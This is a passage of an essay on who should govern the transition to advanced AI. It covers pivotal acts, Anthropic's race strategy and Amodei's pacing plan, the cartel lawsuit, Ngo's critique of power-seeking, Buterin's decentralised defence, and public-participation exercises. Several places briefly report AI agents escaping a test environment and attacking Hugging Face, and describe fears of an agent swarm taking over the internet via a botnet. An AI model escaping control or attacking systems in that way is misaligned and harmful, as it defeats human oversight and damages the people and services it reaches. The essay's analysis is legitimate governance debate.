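Critch also objected that even if somebody must stop dangerous projects, it does not follow that the builders of the first safe system should do it. They could show governments what the technology can do and leave enforcement to institutions with the authority for it. Soares doubted that governments would respond well even to a clear warning. He pointed out that the Covid pandemic had not led them to ban risky experiments on viruses.

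Events in 2026 partly tested this disagreement. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that in July about 1,200 AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. When AI companies called for caution two months later, President Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Yet that month his administration announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and a voluntary safety accord with American companies. Governments did more than Soares's pessimism would suggest, but much less than Critch's alternative requires.

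Soares now works to persuade governments. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Eliezer Yudkowsky call for an international treaty to halt the development of superhuman AI. His earlier argument always treated action by a small group as a last resort, so the call for a treaty doesn't refute it, but it does suggest that even he does not think it is too late for other options.

### Whether lasting control by a few would be so bad

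Soares wants the group to give up its power. In August 2026, a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated the dangers of AI, considered what would happen if one person or a small group kept that power. The contributor imagined an AI that is far more capable than people and obeys whoever controls it, and concluded that concentrated control might be the least bad practical option.

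Much of the case for a small group taking the lead is about the risks of distributing advanced AI widely. If many people each have an AI that can invent weapons and build better AI, everyone's survival depends on finding a defence against whatever any of them tries. Preventing the attacks would mean monitoring almost all computing and manufacturing, and whoever did the monitoring would hold the concentrated power that wide distribution was meant to avoid.

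The author also thinks rulers would be better in these conditions than history suggests. Past rulers feared rivals, needed their subjects' labour and listened to advisers who flattered them, and the author believes bad management caused far more famine deaths than malice did. Someone with a loyal superhuman AI would have no rivals to fear and could get an honest answer to any question. Such a ruler could be generous while giving up almost nothing, and a long period of security might make a reasonably decent person better.

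On this basis, the author puts the chance of good or very good results at 90–99% and the chance of a truly horrible outcome, such as rule by a sadist, at 1–10%. The author would prefer a small cooperative group to a single ruler, and a slowdown or pause to either, but concedes that all of this is far too uncertain to bet the future on.

The percentages are one person's guesses, and we can't check them against history because nobody has ever held such secure power. Even if they are right, a one-in-ten chance of permanent horror is a large risk to impose on people who never agreed to it. The author accepts that competing for power makes people worse, but whoever ended up in control might have just won the fiercest such competition in history. The author also expects the ruler to hear critics call him a tyrant and to ask his AI whether they have a point, but the critics could do nothing if he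 chose to ignore them.

The argument against giving everyone dangerous AI is more persuasive, but it does not by itself justify a single ruler. A handful of rival powers might hold each other in check, as nuclear-armed states have so far. The author doubts this would last, because each side could keep inventing new weapons and whoever struck first might win. Much of the disagreement depends on whether the author is right about this, which nobody can settle yet.

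### Joining the race in order to make it safer

Anthropic asks for much less power than this. It wants to be among the leading developers and to influence the others from that position. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, the company called this strategy a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to people who care less about safety.

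Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explained that November how the bet should pay off. As a set of premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Others will build powerful AI whether or not any one careful group takes part.
2. The danger depends heavily on how developers build it, so careful work can reduce it.
3. A careful company at the frontier can get its competitors to be more careful.
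4. This influence reduces the danger by more than the company's presence in the race adds to it.

If all four are true, careful people should build frontier AI.

Amodei supports the third premise with evidence from hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media, and calls the overall effect the "Race to the Top".

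The argument depends mainly on its fourth premise, that the company does more good from inside the race than it does harm by speeding it up. Even if powerful AI is coming, one more well-funded competitor could bring it forward by a year, and researchers might have learned to control it in that year. So the claim that others will build it anyway does not by itself justify joining them.

Amodei writes that a leading company can pull others upwards with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field," and he admits that this harm is real. He still thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But the hiring story shows only that rivals copied some good practices. Weighing that benefit against the acceleration would require knowing how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic, which nobody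 can observe directly.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic prompts its rivals not only to copy its precautions but also to race to match its models. The spread of those precautions doesn't justify the race if even the best in the industry are inadequate, as he believes they are. He also notes that Amodei admits a company can still influence others from second place, though less powerfully. If so, Anthropic could accept less influence and stop advancing the frontier.

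Amodei replies that stopping would be "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects enormous benefits from the technology, and believes it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find this out. The promise matters because it states the main condition under which, by Amodei's argument, Anthropic should leave the race. As he states it, the company itself would judge whether that condition had been met.

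### Slowing down together

By September 2026 Amodei had decided that careful building was not enough, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which had made progress drastically faster since about that summer. Second, the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly controlled swarm of agents might attempt. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

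Amodei saw little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because he thought the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He later thought an extra year or two would be useful, because researchers could learn this from current models. He still wanted training to continue, but slowly enough for companies to make their models safe and for outsiders to confirm it.

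His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside examiners lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

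Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The other two steps need cooperation, because a company that slows down alone falls behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all would prefer to slow down together. Evaluators could help by checking whether rivals are slowing down too, so that no company has to take their word for it.

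The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, but no two of their leaders proposed the same thing (Infobae, *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar*, 2026).

Sam Altman came closest to Amodei, promising that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. The next day, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he added that companies did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work. He did not promise to let evaluators in, and pointed instead to his July proposal for an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight. Companies would give this body their most capable models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily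 and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. According to Infobae, the body could also coordinate a slowdown if one seemed necessary.

Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". He later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would not address Amodei's main worry, since most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident were running a model that OpenAI had never released. Mark Zuckerberg was less supportive, implying that the industry did not need a common slowdown. He said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported.

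Senator Bernie Sanders thought the plan was too weak. The Tribune's *Direction is correct* quotes him calling for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily objected to who had written the rules, and called the proposed arrangement a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

### The cartel charge

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit what they supply or to fix its price. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of their products. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. In one, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that his company had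 been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The subscribers don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They also accept that any company may slow down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). The companies can answer that their leaders proposed different things and that their public statements did not specify a common speed. But a slowdown without common terms would do little to solve the prisoner's dilemma.

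In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explained in June why a coordinated pause could be illegal. American courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output without considering any justification. A safety justification might fail even if a court considered it. A society of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected this argument as contrary to the basic policy of antitrust law. To be effective, a pause would also need firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, which would prove that an agreement exists. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on outsiders, but doubts that a company's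 lawyers would want to rely on that.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes a political version of the charge, arguing that expensive rules would crush new companies while established ones could afford to comply. Amodei had answered similar criticism in August. Fortune (2026) reports that the rules he favoured exempted companies whose models fell short of the frontier.

That exemption does protect small companies, but only while they stay behind. A challenger would lose it just as its models became good enough to threaten the leaders, and a common speed limit could then keep it from overtaking them. Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant that companies could be cautious without falling behind their competitors, but his critics accuse him of protecting the leaders'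 advantage.

Amodei proposes that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". An article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could copy the exemption it already gives to companies that share information about cyberattacks. Felstead thinks a statute would be cleaner but is unlikely to pass soon. If the law required companies to stop when a model crossed a specified danger threshold, obeying it would not be a conspiracy.

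Amodei has moved in the same direction. In his September essay, he called regulation the most effective way to set the pace because it also covers companies that refuse to cooperate. In November, he outlined legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems could build their successors. Former British prime minister Rishi Sunak, who advises Anthropic, said that the speed of frontier research "is too important to be left to the labs."

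A law would answer much of the cartel charge, but it would also take the decision about speed away from the companies. Their remaining claim to lead is that someone must act before a law exists. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, argues that companies should set standards together in the meantime because legislation takes time. This is reasonable for a short period, but less so the longer Congress fails to act, because the companies would then be setting the pace for everyone with no end date.

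## The case against trying to control the outcome

Other people who fear advanced AI think no group should make itself responsible for how the transition turns out. They argue that a group trying to guarantee a good result ends up trying to control everyone who might spoil it. Those people resist, and if the group wins anyway, it may hold more power than anyone should.

### Ngo's three claims

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Richard Ngo (2024) made this argument to his fellow AI safety researchers. He called their community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power. Its members raise a lot of money, seek influence inside governments and companies, and try to control how developers shape the values of AI systems. When hiring and awarding grants, they favour people who worry about AI risk. They also keep some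 research and models secret, and recruit school and university students.

Ngo did not mean that these people are selfish, or even wrong to do these things, since nobody gets much done without some power. But a group that only wanted power would take many of the same steps, so outsiders can't easily tell the difference.

He thought the community sought power more than most advocacy groups, and gave three reasons. Many of its members are consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and power helps achieve almost any result. They also feel unusual urgency, because they expect the rest of the world to act too late. And the community focuses on elites with similar motives, partly because it is young and its subject is abstract.

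Ngo's second claim was that people have strong defences against anyone who seems to be gathering power, whatever the motive. He cited public criticism of companies that withheld their models and of billionaire philanthropy, and journalism that treated AI safety as a conspiracy. Researchers in AI ethics had asked whose values the systems would follow. Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, had rallied around open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Ngo thought this wariness was sensible because people often invent good arguments for taking power, so it is useful to look at who would gain it.

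Finally, he expected such strategies to become riskier as the stakes rose. People who took AI seriously early could turn modest investments of money and contacts into much greater power later. But once others realised what control over AI was worth, people who were extremely good at power struggles would join in, and strategies that depended on winning those struggles would become harder to carry out.

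Ngo recommended work that builds legitimacy, such as informing the public and designing ways to stop power from concentrating. He also wanted the community to support broadly competent decision-makers even if they were not yet worried about AI, because they would start to worry as the evidence accumulated.

Ngo later added a third remedy, which he thought might matter most in practice. He wants people to stop believing it is their job to "ensure" that things go well. Someone who believes this has to worry about anyone unreasonable enough to ruin the plan, and so tries to control them. If they push back, that person worries more and seeks more control. Ngo would rather people made contributions that improve the odds if the wider world cooperates. Soares, by contrast, thinks the job of preventing catastrophe falls to whoever is there.

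Ngo worked at OpenAI at the time, but his post did not mention this at first. After readers complained, he added a note disclosing it and explaining that the company had not reviewed the post. Some readers had a larger objection, that OpenAI was seeking far more power than any group in history and that much of the behaviour he described was an attempt to restrain companies like his. Ngo had acknowledged that AI companies seek power too, but said everyone already expected that of them. His job does not make his argument wrong, but if safety groups took his advice and the companies did not, the companies would face less restraint.

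### Influence that does harm

In 2024, Ngo worried mainly that seeking power would backfire. In a talk whose transcript he published in March 2025, he added that a movement could win influence and do great damage with it.

He divided the history of AI safety, and of the effective altruism movement from which much of it grew, into three waves. In the first, which lasted until about 2013, people worked out the ideas. In the second they founded organisations to act on them, and in the third their actions began to affect national politics. A start-up can reasonably chase growth, because at worst it will probably go bust. But someone who shapes the regulation of AI can do enormous harm as well as enormous good, so having a large effect is no longer enough.

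Ngo's cautionary example was environmentalism, which he blamed for blocking nuclear power and so making climate change worse. One reader, himself a critic of the movement, thought this was so one-sided that it would lose the audience, and Ngo conceded that he had put it carelessly. Ngo also listed ways AI safety might go wrong. Restrictions on open-source models might slow research into how AI systems work, and centralising power over AI might make it easier for an AI system to seize that power. He did not claim that any of this had already happened.

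Ngo also said that safety advocates who fear anarchy, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, want central control, while those who fear concentrated power want to spread AI more widely. He leaned towards the second group but thought both had a point. He wanted rules with checks and balances like those of the American constitution, and did not think an agency that could only approve or veto new models would be enough.

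So he does not object to all rules, or to safety groups helping to write them. He compared the community to first responders, who are important but will make a mess if they try to do the whole job themselves.

### Why clear thinking gives no authority over values

In August 2026 Cannon, an American philosopher and technologist, questioned whether better reasoning entitles anyone to more power. He was writing about the rationalists, a community that tries to improve its members' thinking and includes many people who worry about AI. A friend had told him that treating clear thinking as a scarce skill that people can train and test divides those who have it from those who lack it. The friend thought this division could turn into political authority, however the idea was presented, and detected a "stench of fascism". Cannon preferred the word vanguardism. He worried that people would give up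 their decision-making power to clear thinkers who answered to nobody else.

He thinks only a minority of rationalists believe that they can deduce better ethics from better reasoning. He says more of them make the subtler mistake of supposing that, because they understand the facts and risks most clearly, they should settle questions of value for everyone else.

Cannon's answer comes from the philosopher John Dewey, who saw democracy as how people form and change their values and decide what to do with the facts, rather than mainly as a way of establishing facts. On this view, democracy does not compete with expertise. Cannon adds that people create new facts by acting on their values, so even the best expert could not produce the same future without them, and an elite could not settle what everyone wants by announcing it.

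This is a good argument against anyone who would choose humanity's long-term future for it. It has less force against Soares, who wants to prevent extinction and leave the larger choices to others. Nearly everyone wants to survive, so much of the disagreement with him is about facts, such as how likely a disaster is. But people can also disagree about how much freedom or medical progress to give up to reduce that risk slightly, which clear thinking alone does not settle.

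Cannon concludes that power should be formally decentralised, but this needs a further argument, because people can form and revise shared values through a central institution such as a national parliament.

### Buterin's defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, prefers decentralisation for a more practical reason. In 2023 he complained that both sides of Silicon Valley's argument over AI had too many plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power", according to the cryptocurrency news site Unchained.

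Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, proposed speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and do not require a central authority. He imagined a future pandemic that dies out without harsh government measures because buildings filter their air, pocket devices detect the virus, and any modern hospital can make a vaccine from published instructions. He wanted similar progress in securing computers and helping people recognise false information.

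Buterin thinks free societies depend on defence being easy. Where attack is easier, he expects people to fight until the strongest party rules. Spreading powerful technology without better defences would therefore leave a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a protector who takes power permanently. But a central authority can also cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. Buterin's example is Covid. He thinks government-funded research on viruses may have started it, and the World Health Organization was slow to recognise that it was airborne.

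The objection Buterin found most compelling was that there might not be enough time. His programme might work over half a century, but some people in AI safety expected superintelligent AI in about six years. If they were right, somebody also had to slow down the dangerous work. Buterin accepted this and proposed legal liability for harm done with AI. He was especially interested in making owners of equipment liable if an AI hacked it and used it to cause a catastrophe, because this would give people everywhere a reason to secure their systems.

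If he decided that liability was too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by about 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI hardware would contain a security chip that shut it down unless it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the three bodies could not keep a favoured company or army running while shutting down everyone else.

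This would be a central off switch, and any one of the three could use it by refusing to sign. It would give its holders much less power than a pivotal act, because they could stop AI but not use it to rule. Buterin leaves open who would choose the three bodies. He calls both measures stopgaps, because he expects that in five years a laptop will be able to do what takes a supercomputer today. The defences would have to be ready by then.

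One reader pointed out that Buterin's earlier examples of successful defence, such as the responses to smog and acid rain, came after people had lived with the problem for years. An engineered virus or a hostile superhuman AI might not give people that much time. If AI can help an amateur make a dangerous virus before hospitals can make the vaccine, distributing AI widely would help attackers before defenders. Somebody would then have to restrict the models that gave such help, which again raises the question of who decides.

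Decentralised systems also tend to develop centres. According to ForkLog, the developer Péter Szilágyi complained that success in Ethereum depends on winning over five or ten people around Buterin. He called Buterin "a victim of his own success", much as Michels blamed oligarchy on the needs of organisation. Belshaw's *The concentration of power in AI labs* summarises Alex Chalmers's more general argument that decentralisation works only within a framework that can coordinate local actors, set limits and step in when things go wrong.

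### Whether safety needs power

Some readers accepted much of Ngo's description but drew the opposite conclusion. Will Aldred, commenting on Ngo's post, suggested that safety advocates should get better at winning power struggles. He admitted this would be uncooperative but thought it worth pursuing to some degree. Another commenter doubted that competent officials or a more legitimate movement would help much, and thought people with a rare combination of qualities needed to be in power. But this commenter also wanted limits on that power from the beginning, and distrusted anyone who promised that its proper use would become clear later.

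Ngo replied that people who expect disaster tend to overrate power-seeking because of a common bias in human thinking. On its own, this answer is weak because, like Lenin's appeal to bourgeois influence, it explains why opponents might believe something without showing that they are wrong.

His better argument is that more people will become worried as AI improves, so the movement can gain allies without controlling them. In September 2026 the companies called for a slower pace, which gives this some support, although their leaders did not agree on what slowing down meant. But these new allies would arrive too late if the first unmistakable warning were the catastrophe itself.

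Lukas Gloor questioned Ngo's advice to look for competence instead of concern about AI, because he thought people who still dismissed the risk probably lacked some important kind of competence. He expected this inference to become stronger with time. Ngo agreed, but said that people who take the risk seriously typically lack a different kind. In his experience, people who are good at very abstract thinking are rarely also good at acting in complicated, fast-moving situations. Both may be right, which is a reason to involve both kinds of people and put neither in sole charge.

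### Whether the concept is too broad

Another commenter asked whether someone who attends a networking event hoping for a job in housing policy is seeking power. Ngo answered that attending one event does not count, but taking every opportunity to pitch oneself to the most powerful people does. He was describing a pattern, and he had said only that it had a downside, not that it was always bad. This is a fair defence, but it does little to help a group decide whether to accept a particular grant or government post.

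The comparison with other movements is also uncertain. A critic asked how Ngo knew that AI safety groups sought more power than the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, or the Fabian Society, which promoted socialism in Britain. Ngo pointed to the features he thought set the AI safety community apart and also cited its rapid growth, but he gave no measurement.

The concept is more useful if we also ask whether outsiders can take the power back. A group that raises money to inform the public gains influence, but donors can stop giving and readers can ignore it, whereas people cannot easily escape the power of a group whose allies decide which models anyone may release. Ngo lists fundraising alongside attempts to control the values of AI systems, although the two differ greatly in how easily outsiders can take back the power they bring.

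### What the backlash confirms

If people resist power-seeking whatever its motive, some critics should object even when they accept that the motive is good. The antitrust lawsuit of September 2026 fits that prediction well, because the subscribers did not call the safety concerns fake but still objected to rivals setting the pace together.

Buterin's break with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, is another example. In 2021 he gave it cryptocurrency that it later sold for about $500 million, according to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*. The institute then moved towards cultural and political advocacy. 36Crypto says he saw this as materially different from the research-based approach he had agreed to support. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* reports that he warned that big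 political campaigns about AI safety could lead to authoritarian outcomes or a global backlash.

Here the criticism came from a donor who shares the fear of superintelligent AI. But his case is awkward for Ngo's remedies, because Ngo thought that work focused on informing the public would look less like power-seeking, and public campaigns do some of that. One of Ngo's readers had joked that Ngo would someday have to write about society's defences against people who focus on legitimacy.

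Other opposition would probably have come anyway. Companies and investors rarely welcome rules that cost them money, whoever proposes them. When Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, he was denying the danger, so his remark is weak evidence of how people react to power-seeking.

Ngo argued in 2024 that safety advocates had made their political position worse by attacking open-source AI, which helped to turn accelerationism from a group of anonymous posters into an organised political force. He thought this might lead to a Trump White House strongly opposed to AI regulation. Trump's later remarks make his forecast look reasonable, but they do not confirm that these attacks were the cause, because accelerationists would have had reason to fight any serious attempt to slow AI down.

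A later reviewer of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* went further, calling the post basically irrelevant to what the movement should do. The reviewer argued that American politics will polarise AI safety as it becomes prominent, unless the country changes its electoral system. Advocates would then have to choose between attracting enough attention to pass laws and avoiding a partisan fight. This prediction may be too pessimistic, since in September 2026 both Elon Musk and Bernie Sanders wanted more caution, though they disagreed about how much. The objection is still serious, because nobody can observe how the same demands would have fared if safety groups had sought less power.

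Ngo's claim that the defences are strong is harder to support. He says the public is hostile to the big AI companies because they are strongly power-seeking, yet that hostility has not stopped them from building increasingly capable models. Public resistance may work mainly against people who do not yet have much power.

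## The case for a public decision, and the ways tried of asking the public

Ngo's advice is about how safety groups should behave once they are trying to influence the transition. Other critics object to the earlier decision to build these systems at all. They think the public should have made that decision and was never asked.

### Consent to the risk itself

The journalist Garrison Lovely made this objection in his essay of 26 November 2026. He argues that if AI is as transformative as Amodei believes, any legitimate democratic process would start with whether to build it, but Amodei and his competitors decided that themselves, and the public may eventually get to comment on the details. Lovely asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who developed nuclear weapons first and was merely open to governments having a say in their use. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*,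 likewise accuses the companies of talking about democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technology without people's consent.

A surgeon needs a patient's consent to operate, and asking where the patient would like the scar does not obtain it. But a decision that affects a whole population can't require every person's consent, because a single refusal would block it. Governments, for example, let aircraft fly over houses without asking each owner.

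A more defensible version of the case for a public decision covers only risks that are grave, irreversible and impossible to opt out of. It holds that the people exposed to such a risk should control whoever decides whether to take it, and that they should get to decide early, before the builders have spent so much that stopping becomes hard.

This version is especially awkward for safety-focused companies because it can rely on their own estimates of the danger. A developer who thinks the danger is imaginary can at least say there is nothing to consent to. But Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years at more than 10%, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*.

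One reply is that the public can already refuse advanced AI through Congress. People in a free country may usually build what no law forbids, and Congress has not forbidden this. Bolt thinks it is acceptable that nobody elected Amodei, and nobody voted on electricity or the internet either. But the inventors of those technologies did not warn that their inventions might kill everyone. Congress's failure to act may also reflect deadlock or lobbying, so it is weak evidence that Americans have agreed to let companies build advanced AI.

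### Who defines the danger

Someone has to write the question before the public can be asked. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked in the field of existential risk, argued that their small and unrepresentative field was defining both the danger and the acceptable remedies. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of some other permanent ruin of humanity's future.

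Cremer and Kemp called the field's most influential outlook the "techno-utopian approach". It combines the hope of transforming human beings through technology, the belief that more happy lives make a better world, and the view that the distant future matters most. Few people outside the field hold all three.

Cremer and Kemp argued that these beliefs affect which remedies look reasonable. One influential definition of existential catastrophe includes a civilisation surviving but never fulfilling its technological potential. Anyone who accepts this definition will find it hard to see permanently giving up a technology as the safe option. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study how humanity might die out separately from what sort of future would be best. They also wanted a more diverse field and democratic control over its policy recommendations.

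The field has changed since 2021, and some of its best-known members, including Soares, now campaign for a treaty to stop superhuman AI. An unrepresentative group can also be right about a danger. But people can agree with Amodei about the risk without valuing the benefits as much as he does. Someone who cares less about rapid medical progress could accept all his forecasts and still prefer to go without the technology.

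### What Amodei says about democracy

Amodei concedes much of this. He told Cooper that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, just before saying that "honestly, no one" had elected him. Rogelberg reports that Amodei gave this discomfort as one reason for favouring regulation.

Infobae's *Durante demasiado tiempo la industria le mintió a la gente* (2026) reports that he went further in September 2026, telling Jo Ling Kent of CBS that it had always been strange for a private company to build this technology and that he agreed with people who ask why a government doesn't do it. When Kent told him that people feel a few companies do as they like, he said he knew, had never wanted that, and thought "we" had to find a way to make it stop being true. He also told CNN that the technology "belongs to all of us".

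He is much less definite about what should replace the present arrangement. When Kent asked whether he would give the technology up to the government, he said he would give it to "the right combination of governments", then softened this to "some kind of oversight, some kind of joint governance", which he said would take years. He worried that any government acting alone might misuse AI as readily as a company might. The Pentagon had declared his company a supply chain risk earlier that year, so he had practical reasons to think about how governments use their power.

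Lovely was responding to a statement Amodei made in November. Axios had reported that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei called it absurd to attribute this view to him, and said he constantly stressed in his essays "the need for AI to be governed by legitimate democratic processes".

Lovely compared that with Amodei's earlier remarks in a February podcast with Dwarkesh Patel. Amodei suggested that representative governments could contribute to the constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave, but immediately added, "I wouldn't do this today because the legislative process is so slow."

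Legislatures are slow, and a single government could abuse powerful AI. But Amodei also thinks powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027, so if joint governance takes years to set up, it would start after the decision it was meant to govern. Lovely concludes that Amodei regards democratic involvement as a "nice-to-have".

Amodei can answer that he wants to slow the technology down partly for this reason. In his September essay he wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used." A slower pace would give legislatures more time. But a say in how people use a technology still assumes that somebody builds it, and Lovely objects to that assumption.

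### A thousand Americans and Claude's principles

In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked members of the public to write an alternative to Claude's constitution, which was then a list of principles compiled by employees. During Claude's training, a grader model chose whichever of two answers better fitted a principle, and Claude learned to produce answers of the preferred kind. Anthropic's policy memo *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledged that a small number of developers mostly set the values of AI models, and that the public had little opportunity to take part.

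For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company. The sample represented the country by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race, because the company's tools did not allow it. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In pilots without this filter, confused participants had submitted statements unrelated to AI.

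Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied 21 example statements, and each participant had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. The group contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators from the Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that the training method could not carry out, which left 275 statements.

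Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they voted. To score a statement, the researchers multiplied the estimated share of the first group that agreed with it by the share of the second. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score was 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. They chose this cut-off so that the public's list would have 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. After they merged similar statements, the public's list had 75 principles to Anthropic's 58, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023).

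*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is only partly fair, because a statement needed broad support in both groups, so the larger group could not simply outvote the smaller. But the scoring protects only the groups that the software finds, and someone whose opinion is rare in both has almost no influence.

The method also avoids disagreements instead of settling them. Some participants wanted the AI to put the common good before individual rights, others wanted the reverse, and the list included neither statement. Parliaments and elections exist largely to decide questions like that. Where two accepted principles conflicted, the researchers left the trade-off to the model.

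They then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's emphasised impartiality and accessibility for disabled people more. The model trained on the public's constitution performed about as well as the other in maths and language, and showed less stereotyping in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

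Americans had written one model's principles, but its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans of every political leaning because it declined more questions about political opinions. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its constitution.

Anthropic kept the final say. Both models were experiments, and Anthropic published the many judgement calls it and its partner had made. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added one principle from the exercise, about respecting disability rights. Lovely writes that the participants met to "collectively update Claude's constitution", which overstates what they achieved.

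His main criticism still holds after the correction. He calls such exercises little more than "market research", because the company decides whether and how to use the answers. The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" A statement that Anthropic should stop building more powerful models could not have become a rule for a chatbot, so the moderators would probably have removed it as irrelevant.

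OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025, when it asked more than 1,000 people in various countries about the rules for its models. It adopted some of the changes they favoured and declined others.

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), the American planner Sherry Arnstein ranked methods like these by how much power they give the public. She placed consultation on the fourth of eight rungs and called it tokenism, because people in charge can listen and then do as they please. Both companies' exercises belong there. Publishing the method and data, as Anthropic did, helps outsiders see when a company ignores the results, but they still cannot make the company use them.

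### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly involves fewer people and gives them more time. Organisers choose members by lot, adjust the selection to resemble the population, and let the members question experts before they write recommendations. This should produce more considered judgements than quick votes on a website.

The Belgian government convened 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends in early 2024, while it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. The residents gave their recommendations on AI to politicians, who had no duty to follow them. In Britain, the campaign group Connected by Data assembled a panel of 11 people in November 2023, when governments met at Bletchley Park to discuss AI safety. The panel attended events around the summit and published its own recommendations. A group that small can have a good discussion but cannot reliably represent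 the range of opinion in a country.

Companies have used the method too. In October 2023 Meta and Stanford University organised online discussions among 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States about how AI chatbots should behave. The group was much larger and more international, but Meta chose the subject and could decide what to do with the results.

All three were advisory, and none let its members decide whether companies should build superhuman AI. Assemblies can have more power when a government commits in advance to act on their proposals. In 2017 Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, with 99 members and a judge in the chair, recommended loosening the country's constitutional ban on abortion. The government put a repeal to a referendum the following year, and 66% of voters approved it. The French president Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member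 climate convention "without filter", but then rejected some and weakened others. What politicians did afterwards explains the difference more than how the members deliberated.

### What surveys have found

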